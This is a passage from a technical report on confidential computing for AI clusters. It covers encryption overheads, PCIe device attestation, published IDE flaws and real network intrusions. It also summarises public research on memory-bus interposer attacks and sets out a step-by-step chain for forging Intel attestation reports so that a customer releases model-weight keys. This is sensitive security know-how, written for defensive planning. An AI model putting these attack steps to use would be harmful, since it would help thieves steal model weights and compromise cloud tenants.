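Transfer speed also depends on the size of each copy. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.4 GB/s for 16 MB copies, but only 1.9 GB/s for 64 KB and 0.13 GB/s for 4 KB, because each copy takes a fixed time to set up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so one layer's share of the cache is about 34 MB and would move at nearly full speed. Copying the whole cache in 64 KB pieces would take about 1.4 seconds for each trip between CPU and GPU.

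### When the delay matters

Large services often use one set of servers to read prompts and another to write answers, so each request's KV cache has to cross the network. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) calls this arrangement standard for large-scale serving. It measures the network load as the size of a prompt's KV cache divided by the time needed to read the prompt.

CC mode's detour would hold up a GPU if the GPU produced KV cache faster than the detour could carry it. A dense model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. In Asad and Grunseid's training test, each B200 performed about 550 trillion operations per second in CC mode. At that rate, one GPU reads about 3,900 tokens per second and produces 1.3 GB of KV cache per second, well below even the 3.5 GB/s figure. The software could avoid much of the delay by sending each layer's cache while the GPU computes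 the next layer.

A mixture-of-experts model with 6 billion active weights needs about a twelfth as much arithmetic per token as Llama. If its cache entries were as large as Llama's, a GPU could produce about 15 GB of them per second, more than the encrypted channel can carry. Many newer models have smaller caches, so an operator would have to calculate the rate for the model in question.

Existing software would also need changes. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a production system in which the answering server reserves space for the KV cache and sends the prompt-reading server the address to write it to. The prompt-reading server then writes the cache by RDMA, one layer at a time, and the answering server counts the arrivals to determine when to start. In CC mode the network card can't write to the GPU, so the CPU would have to receive, decrypt and forward every piece. The system also signals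 that a layer is ready through memory shared by the CPU and GPU, which CC mode slows down.

An operator can avoid the detour by processing prompts and generating answers on the same server, since many models fit on the eight GPUs that one confidential virtual machine can have.

### Estimated cost for training

Training across servers sends gradients through the same channels. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per step on eight B200s in CC mode. Its gradients would take 82 GB at two bytes each, or about 10 GB per GPU. If many such servers trained the model together using a ring all-reduce, each GPU would send and receive about 20 GB per step.

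With one 400 Gb/s card per GPU and GPUDirect RDMA, the gradient transfer would take about 0.4 seconds. Through the bounce buffers it would take at least 2 seconds, and perhaps 4, because a single CPU core seems to handle each GPU's encryption in both directions. A step would then take 13% to 26% longer than on one server, unless the GPUs could compute during the transfer. This would add to the 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted traffic inside the server. Training methods that gather weights from remote servers would slow down much more.

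Heavy traffic also uses up keys faster. NVIDIA warns that an application in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode will crash if it runs out of AES-GCM starting values. That mode can't replace its keys while running, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine. As of August 2025, NVIDIA didn't support key replacement in Blackwell's single-GPU CC mode either. But NVIDIA wrote in a white paper that month that the software replaces keys automatically, so a customer planning a long training run should check whether their driver does.

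### Few measurements beyond one server

Most published benchmarks of confidential AI use only one server. Asad and Grunseid used a single machine, as did NVIDIA for its B300 results. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested how many simultaneous users a cloud service could handle with Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs can make distributed training much slower. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues examined a ring all-reduce in which every GPU must encrypt and tag the data it sends, then check and decrypt the data it receives. With four GPUs, a training step took 8 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

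These figures are far worse than the 11% to 13% measured on Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. Traffic between servers still depends on software encryption, but most training jobs send less data between servers than within them. The estimate of 13% to 26% seems more realistic for a well-designed job, though testing is advisable before budgeting for a large confidential cluster.

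### How TDISP and IDE admit a device

Intel's system for admitting devices with TDISP and encrypting their PCIe links with IDE is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. In outline, a device joins like this:

1. The device proves its identity with a signed certificate and reports what firmware it runs.
2. A trusted manager on the CPU and a matching component in the device agree on keys and turn on IDE. Intel's manager is firmware that runs on the CPU itself, while AMD uses a separate security processor.
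3. The host assigns the device, or a part of it, to the virtual machine, and the device locks its settings.
4. The virtual machine asks for a report on the device and checks it.
5. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the device starts running and can read and write private memory directly.

Williams, a Linux developer, explains that the trusted manager mediates between the device and the software on the host and in the virtual machine. The host still does the setup, but it can't force the virtual machine to accept a device.

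Admitting the GPU into the confidential VM's trust boundary removes the bounce buffers between the GPU and the CPU. Asad and Grunseid expect GPUDirect RDMA to work if the platform supports TDISP for both the GPU and the network card. The GPU could then send data over an encrypted PCIe link to the network card, which would have the data in plaintext before encrypting it for the network with PSP or IPsec.

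If the GPU and the network card could share an IDE key directly, a tensor would still be encrypted and decrypted three times between the two GPUs. Hardware would do all of this at close to link speed. Any PCIe switch between the GPU and the card would have to forward the encrypted traffic without decrypting it, as Nertney and Mandakolathur note for connections between CPU and GPU.

### What ships today

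No part of the chain was fully ready in the first half of 2026.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, can set up IDE on AMD servers but has only skeleton code for assigning a device to a confidential virtual machine. That same month, Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* proposed the next part of AMD's support, which would let the virtual machine's operating system accept a device and stop forcing its traffic through bounce buffers. It left device attestation and direct access to private memory for later stages.

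Intel's support was further behind. In March, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) proposed link encryption for TDX Connect. Xu called the target of Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". Some of the groundwork, in *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026), entered a development branch only in late May, so the rest probably missed that version. Cloud companies can run modified kernels, though, and may offer these features before the standard kernel does.

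| Component | Support for TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|
| Linux on AMD | IDE since version 6.19; accepting devices proposed in February 2026 |
| Linux on Intel | IDE proposed in March 2026 |
| NVIDIA's GPU drivers | Bounce buffers only in the 580 series (August 2025); TDISP not available on Asad and Grunseid's system in June 2026 |
| NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card | Neither appears in its datasheet or manual |

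The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur is inconsistent about whether Blackwell GPUs can already use TDISP and IDE. One passage presents them as an available alternative, given a suitable CPU, firmware and driver, while another describes them as a future feature. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list only bounce-buffer modes.

Network cards are the least certain part. NVIDIA's November 2025 datasheet for the *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*, a card for Rubin servers, lists secure boot, device attestation, and hardware encryption for IPsec, TLS and PSP, but not TDISP or IDE. The omission doesn't prove that the card lacks them, but a buyer should ask whether it supports them.

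NVIDIA also says its earlier ConnectX-8 card enables "enhanced confidential computing capabilities" in servers with several GPUs, but doesn't explain how. The card contains a PCIe switch, so the claim may only mean that the switch lets encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU pass through. The claim doesn't show that a confidential virtual machine can trust the card with plaintext.

### Flaws in the IDE standard

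In December 2025, a notice from the US vulnerability-reporting centre, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), described three flaws in IDE:

- CVE-2025-9612: a receiving port lacks an integrity check, so an attacker may be able to reorder traffic and make the receiver process old data.
- CVE-2025-9613: after a request times out, the receiver may accept wrong data if an attacker injects a packet with the matching request number.
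- CVE-2025-9614: when an encrypted stream closes or changes keys, leftover packets may remain, and the receiver may accept them.

To exploit the flaws, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe connection. That rules out most remote thieves, but the cloud company's own technicians may have it, and IDE exists partly to protect customers from them. The attacker could feed the receiver old or corrupted data. The notice doesn't describe any way to read plaintext, so the flaws threaten the correctness of a model's results more than the secrecy of its weights.

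PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCIe standard, has drafted a correction for versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to current PCIe 5 hardware. Customers will get the fix through firmware updates. Because IDE works below the operating system, software may not detect an attack, so customers should use attestation to check that the server has the corrected firmware.

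The notice lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected, without giving a reason. It lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the AI cloud company CoreWeave as unknown.

### Trusting the network card

According to the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* code, a virtual machine has to accept a device into its trusted computing base before the device can run. For a network card, that means trusting a small computer that is connected to the outside world, handles plaintext and holds the network keys. A flaw in the card's firmware could then expose any private memory the card can reach.

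The card's attestation therefore has to prove several things:

- **Identity:** the card is genuine, and it is the same card that sits at the other end of the encrypted PCIe link.
- **Firmware:** the version is current. According to NVIDIA, the ConnectX-9 accepts signed firmware from the host, the network or the server's management controller. As with the GPU, the customer has to compare the report with a list of approved versions.
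- **Settings:** debugging is off, and nothing tells the card to copy packets elsewhere. The ConnectX-9 has programmable functions and can run the host's packet-forwarding rules, so the report has to cover these too.
- **Separation:** other users of the card can't reach the customer's data. One ConnectX-9 can serve many virtual machines and up to four servers.

The settings must also stay fixed after the check, because the report would be useless if the host could later change them without removing the card from the protected system.

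Each server also needs evidence about the server it is communicating with. With one virtual machine, eight GPUs and eight network cards per server, a job on 128 servers involves 2,176 attestation reports. A central service could check them all and give network keys only to the servers that pass, but the customer would have to trust that service as well.

Customers could also admit the GPU to the virtual machine's trust boundary but leave the network card outside it. The GPU could then use private memory directly, and the virtual machine's CPU would encrypt data before it reached the network card.

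| Design | What the card handles | CPU encryption and decryption per transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Today's CC mode | Ciphertext | Four operations, limited to about 10 GB/s per GPU |
| TDISP for the GPU only | Ciphertext | Two operations, which several cores could share |
| TDISP for the GPU and the card | Plaintext | None |

Filling a 400 Gb/s link this way would take about four CPU cores for each direction in each server. With eight network cards, that is a lot of CPU time, but a service that only moves KV caches between servers may not need the full speed. For that kind of service, keeping the card untrusted is probably worth the extra CPU time, at least until customers can check network cards as thoroughly as they can check GPUs.

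## Which attackers can still reach plaintext?

CC mode combined with end-to-end encryption keeps plaintext from people who control the servers' software or the network, as long as the hardware protections hold. Without CC mode, a server's administrator can read everything on it, even if the operator encrypts the network. An attacker who can physically open the server is harder to stop. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys that CC mode relies on, and Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope.

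### Six attackers, four configurations

The table compares what each attacker can read in four configurations of a job that runs on several servers:

- Link encryption: MACsec protects every Ethernet cable, and CC mode is off.
- End-to-end encryption: the network cards encrypt traffic between servers, and CC mode is off.
- CC mode: every server runs CC mode and every cable has MACsec, but the customer's software doesn't encrypt what it sends to other servers.
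- CC mode with end-to-end encryption: software in the confidential virtual machines also encrypts that traffic before it reaches the network card.

| Attacker | Link encryption | End-to-end encryption | CC mode | CC mode with end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tapping a cable | Sizes and timing | Sizes and timing | Sizes and timing | Sizes and timing |
| Someone controlling a switch or its management software | All traffic through the switch | Sizes, timing and addresses | All traffic through the switch | Sizes, timing and addresses |
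| Host administrator or hypervisor | Everything on the server | Everything on the server | Traffic to other servers | Sizes and timing |
| Another tenant | Nothing by design; everything after a breakout | Nothing by design; everything after a breakout | Nothing by design; traffic to other servers after a breakout | Nothing by design; sizes and timing after a breakout |
| Technician with physical access | Everything on the server, and all traffic through the switches | Everything on the server | Traffic to other servers; NVLink traffic in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode | NVLink traffic in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode |
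| Someone who alters a switch, network card or host firmware before delivery | Everything the altered part handles | Everything an altered server part handles; sizes and timing from a switch | Traffic to other servers | Sizes and timing |

The table assumes that the CPU and GPU protections work as designed and that the customer checks the attestation reports. In a breakout, a tenant escapes from their container or virtual machine and takes over the host.

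"Traffic to other servers" can include the whole model, because some training methods send weights across the network. The CC mode column also applies to customers who rely on the card for network encryption.

The first row covers only Ethernet cables. The CPUs in a 72-GPU Blackwell rack don't support confidential computing, so someone who could tap the rack's NVLink cables would probably find plaintext.

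The last row leaves out altered CPU or GPU chips, which could expose everything in all four configurations. Attestation proves that a chip has a genuine identity key and runs approved firmware, but it can't reveal changes to the chip's circuits.

### Taps on cables

In October 2013, the Washington Post reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart were copying data from fibre-optic links between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. Google encrypted its connections with users, but its internal links still carried plaintext. Google was already working on encrypting those links and sped up the work that year.

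MACsec would have defeated this kind of tap.

### Intrusions into switches and routers

In 2024, the security company Sygnia found that a group it calls Velvet Ant and links to China had broken into a customer's Cisco Nexus data-centre switches. The group already had an administrator's password and used a previously unknown flaw to get from the switches' restricted command line to the underlying Linux system. There it installed software that could run commands, transfer files and relay connections to other machines. Administrators normally don't see the Linux system, so the intruders could hide there.

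Another group, Salt Typhoon, used network equipment to collect traffic. US agencies attribute the group to the Chinese government and say it broke into several American telephone companies. Cisco's researchers reported in February 2025 that the group had mostly logged in with stolen passwords, stayed in one network for more than three years, and used its own tool to capture packets on remote Cisco devices. That August, agencies from 13 countries listed port mirroring among the attackers' techniques in an advisory on related intrusions. A thief could use the same feature to copy tensors from a MACsec switch.

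Software that manages many switches is a more valuable target than a single switch. In October 2024, Cisco fixed a flaw in its Nexus Dashboard Fabric Controller that let a user with few privileges run commands as an administrator on every switch the software managed. Cisco didn't report any intrusion that used the flaw.

None of the public accounts mentions model weights. Salt Typhoon's targets were mostly communications networks, and Sygnia described long-term spying on a single organisation. But a GPU cluster's switches run similar software, and attackers with these abilities could read whatever the switches decrypt. Copying a large model would still require moving terabytes out of the cluster, much more data than the passwords and call records these groups usually collect.

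### Management controllers and GPU containers

An attacker can take over a server through its baseboard management controller. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, controller firmware that several server manufacturers use. The flaw let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass its login. Eclypsium confirmed it in HPE's Cray XD670, a server that holds eight H100s.

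The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack in June 2025. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA didn't name the victims or describe what the attackers reached.

Malware in a controller can also be hard to remove. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malware in the firmware of HP servers' management controllers. It wiped the servers' disks repeatedly and blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded.

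With CC mode off, an attacker who controls the controller can probably get the weights. They can restart the server from a disk image they choose, install software on the host, and read the weights the next time the model loads. With CC mode on, the attacker gets no more than the host's administrator would.

Tenants can also break out through the software that gives containers access to GPUs. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. It let a customer who could run their own container image on a shared server become root on the host, and then read or change other customers' data and models. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had vulnerable software. NVIDIA released a fix, as it had for a similar flaw that Wiz found in 2024. Wiz demonstrated the breakout but didn't report any thefts.

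CC mode helps against such a breakout only if each tenant has a separate confidential virtual machine. If several customers' containers share one, a tenant who escapes their container becomes root in that machine and can read everything there in plaintext.

### Attacks on confidential virtual machines from the host

A host administrator can also look for flaws in the CPU's protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists about a dozen software attacks on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. In some, the hypervisor sends interrupts that corrupt the virtual machine. In another, it supplies hardware description tables that make the virtual machine's operating system run the attacker's code, and the startup attestation doesn't cover those tables. AMD has fixed several of the flaws with firmware and microcode updates, so a customer has to check the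 firmware version in the attestation report.

Shen and Qin's own attack undermines that check on Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD ties the key that signs a report to the firmware version. The chip hashes a secret seed repeatedly, and each firmware version gets a value from a different point in the chain. For example, version 10 gets the result after 245 hashes and version 9 the result after 246. A hash can't be reversed, so someone who breaks into version 9 can't work out version 10's key, but someone with the seed can compute every version's key.

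The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware chip. The researchers rewrote it through the management controller, then used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on AMD's security processor. They extracted the seed by exploiting missing write protection on the processor's fuses, which store permanent settings. This let them make an old, vulnerable system look fully updated. An intruder could do all of this remotely.

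AMD published a notice about the first step in May 2026. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first, which uses an already public flaw. That doesn't help customers much, because the startup code containing the flaw can't be changed. A Milan processor's report is therefore weak evidence that the server is safe. The researchers tested only Milan, and their results may not apply to newer AMD processors.

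The host can also observe a virtual machine's memory accesses without breaking its encryption. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* describes a research tool that records which memory a virtual machine on an Intel CPU accesses, in some cases down to a single cache line. AMD considers these techniques known and out of scope, and recommends writing software whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. The record wouldn't contain the weights' values, but it might reveal a prompt if the software looks up each word in a table. The "sizes and timing" listed for the host in the last column can therefore include memory access patterns.

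### Physical access and altered equipment

Criminals sometimes get physical access to network equipment. In July 2025, the security company Group-IB described how a gang had connected a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, with its own mobile modem to a switch in a bank. The gang used it to bypass the firewall and enter the bank's internal network, but the bank's investigators stopped the gang before it could carry out its planned cash-machine fraud. An ordinary data centre has stricter entry controls, but technicians, cleaners and contractors pass through them every day.

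The NSA is again the best-documented attacker for equipment altered before delivery. In an internal document that Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, the agency describes intercepting servers and routers in the post, installing hidden implants and sending the devices on. One implant made contact months later and gave the agency access to the device's network.

An operator can reinstall a server's firmware when it arrives. Shen and Qin warn that on Milan servers and some AMD workstation processors, the flaw in the startup code would let a supplier hide malicious firmware in a computer that starts normally. AMD recommends rewriting the firmware chip with an official version. Reinstalling firmware can't remove an extra chip on the circuit board.

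### What memory interposers extracted

Membuster, an attack on the memory bus described in 2020 by Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that memory addresses, which CPUs didn't encrypt, reveal what a protected program is doing. The equipment for this kind of work then cost around $170,000, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*. Three studies in 2025 made it much cheaper:

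| Study | Memory | Equipment cost | Protection attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

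Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program in an isolated area called an enclave. Intel's newer TDX protects whole virtual machines but still uses SGX enclaves to sign its attestation reports, so an attack on SGX can also undermine TDX.

#### Battering RAM

Researchers from KU Leuven and other universities built an interposer that redirects memory addresses. It can make two of the CPU's addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can use one address to copy or replace what a protected program stored at the other. CPU makers had added startup checks for this trick after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. The new interposer behaves normally during those checks and starts redirecting addresses only afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025).

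The attack works only on DDR4. Current Intel servers that support TDX use DDR5, but AMD's Milan servers use DDR4 and can host GPUs in CC mode.

#### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap's interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. Underhill (2025) reports in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract cryptographic keys from that traffic. The same group extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail. They built the interposer with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals.

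Both attacks work because Intel's servers encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is deterministic. An observer can tell when the same value appears again at the same address, even without decrypting it. While a program signs a message, it fills a table with known values and then looks up entries that depend on a secret number. By matching the ciphertexts, the observer learns which entries the program used and works out the secret number from them.

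An attacker who learns the one-time number used in a signature can compute the signing key. In a toy version that keeps only remainders after division by 17, the private key is d = 5 and the one-time number is k = 3. The public values are h = 2, which represents the message, and r = 7. The signer chooses s so that s × k and h + r × d leave the same remainder. Here h + r × d is 37, which leaves 3, so s = 1. An attacker who knows k can compute s × k − h = 1 and look for the d that makes 7 × d leave a remainder of 1, which is 5. The researchers needed only one signing operation to extract Intel's key.

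The attacker also needs to control the host's software. The interposer could observe only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules (16 channels) for TDX, so the researchers changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the observed channel. The server's operator could therefore carry out this attack, but not a technician without administrator access.

The method works on data with few possible values, from which an attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts, so it isn't suited to reading weights directly. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, and the same eight rarely recur in the same place in memory with known values. Keys are a more useful target. The researchers extracted attestation keys, a private key from a blockchain program running in an SGX enclave, and signing keys from the widely used OpenSSL library on AMD's Zen 5 processors.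 Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus.

### How a stolen CPU key undermines a GPU

A customer who wants to use a GPU in CC mode checks two reports, which Asad and Grunseid describe for Intel servers. NVIDIA's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in CC mode, and the CPU's report shows that the software using the GPU runs in a protected virtual machine.

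With Intel's key, an attacker can forge the CPU's report:

1. The attacker extracts the key from a server that they own. Intel has certified this key, and its service lists the server as up to date.
2. The attacker creates their own attestation key and signs it with the stolen one.
3. They start an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the host can read, and forge a report which claims that TDX protects it.
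4. They obtain a real report from a GPU in CC mode, which can be in another computer, and present it with the forged one.
5. The customer accepts both reports and sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The weights are then in ordinary host memory. Chuang and colleagues carried out the forgery against two applications built with dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers under TDX. One was a programming notebook tool and the other was a language model front end. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

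The researchers used a correct NVIDIA report that described a different computer, without breaking the GPU's hardware, encryption or attestation key. A customer could avoid this particular attack if the GPU's report identified the virtual machine using the GPU and the customer could trust the CPU's half of that link, which isn't possible when the CPU report is forged.

A stolen attestation key lets an attacker impersonate a safe server the next time someone sends out weights, which large services do often because every new server needs a copy. The key doesn't decrypt a virtual machine that is already running.

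### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD both declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned and states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated it can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs through a microcode update, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

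AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it didn't plan to release any mitigations for Battering RAM. A month later, it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes another attack that requires physical access and is outside its threat model, but it released firmware fixes for that one in December 2025. A firmware update could help in that case, whereas deterministic memory encryption is part of the chip.

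NVIDIA told Ars Technica that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The researchers had bypassed TDX, so mainly the physical controls remain. NVIDIA's stated goal of resisting memory interposers therefore depends on the CPU makers, who don't promise to protect against these devices.

#### Checking where a server is

Since the chips can't be fixed, some services now try to verify a server's location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that today's attestation reports show what code is running on which kind of chip, but not where the chip is. Their design adds a second signature from the cloud company. Each server contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software the machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the virtual machine checks that the TPM's records match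 those in Intel's report. If an attacker combined a TPM report from Google's data centre with a CPU report from a server at home, the records would not match.

The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel CPUs. AMD's reports don't yet contain the running measurements that the design needs. A simpler option is to list the individual CPUs in trusted buildings and send secrets only to those. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are adopting one approach or the other.

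Both approaches protect a customer against an impostor outside the data centre, but not against the company that runs it, because that company certifies the TPMs or supplies the list. Rezabek and colleagues accept this and argue that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

### Should physical attacks be out of scope?

The manufacturers have reasonable arguments. They stated their products' limits before the attacks appeared. Stronger encryption also reduces how much memory can be protected. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX, on PCs, used non-deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB, and that Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support up to 1 TB on servers. Most customers rent from large cloud companies with guards, cameras and logs, where a technician would have trouble installing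 an interposer and changing the operating system unnoticed.

NVLink is a similar case. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode sends plaintext between GPUs, and a user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* whether a physical attacker could read it. The reply, apparently from NVIDIA's staff, was that they could, but that it would be difficult for three reasons:

- NVLink is proprietary, so instruments that can decode it are probably hard to obtain.
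- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one.
- The modification might slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer might notice.

According to the reply, NVIDIA accepted this risk in exchange for speed because customers wanted it.

These obstacles would stop most technicians, but they are weaker against an operator that owns the building. An operator with spare GPUs could try to decode NVLink by recording models it already knows, as in the Hermes attack on PCIe. It could modify the board before the customer used the server, so the customer would have no earlier speed to compare with. It could also blame any errors on a faulty cable or a bad GPU. NVLink signals are much faster than those on a memory bus, so the equipment would cost far more than $1,000. But the price of reading server memory fell by a factor of at least 170 in about five years, which is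 a reason not to rely on today's cost.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker might steal a model and sorts attackers into five groups by resources. The groups range from one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a top-priority operation by a leading state, with around 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The report concludes that AI companies couldn't yet protect weights against the strongest group, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

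RAND's weakest group of attackers could afford a TEE.fail interposer but lacks the skills and access to use it. A state has both, or can get them by recruiting a technician or pressuring the data centre's owner. Against a state, "out of scope" means only that the manufacturer won't fix the problem. A cloud company's concern for its reputation is also weaker protection, because a government may be able to force the company to cooperate and keep it secret.

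RAND nevertheless recommends confidential computing, which is reasonable because most of the 38 methods don't involve opening a server. A state would probably start with stolen passwords, software flaws or an employee who already has access. CC mode removes many of those routes at the host, which makes physical attacks relatively more attractive. The risk from physical attacks depends mainly on who owns the building. It is small for an AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider in its own country. If the company places its weights in a data centre that a foreign government controls, the manufacturers don't claim to protect against the attacker it should worry about most.
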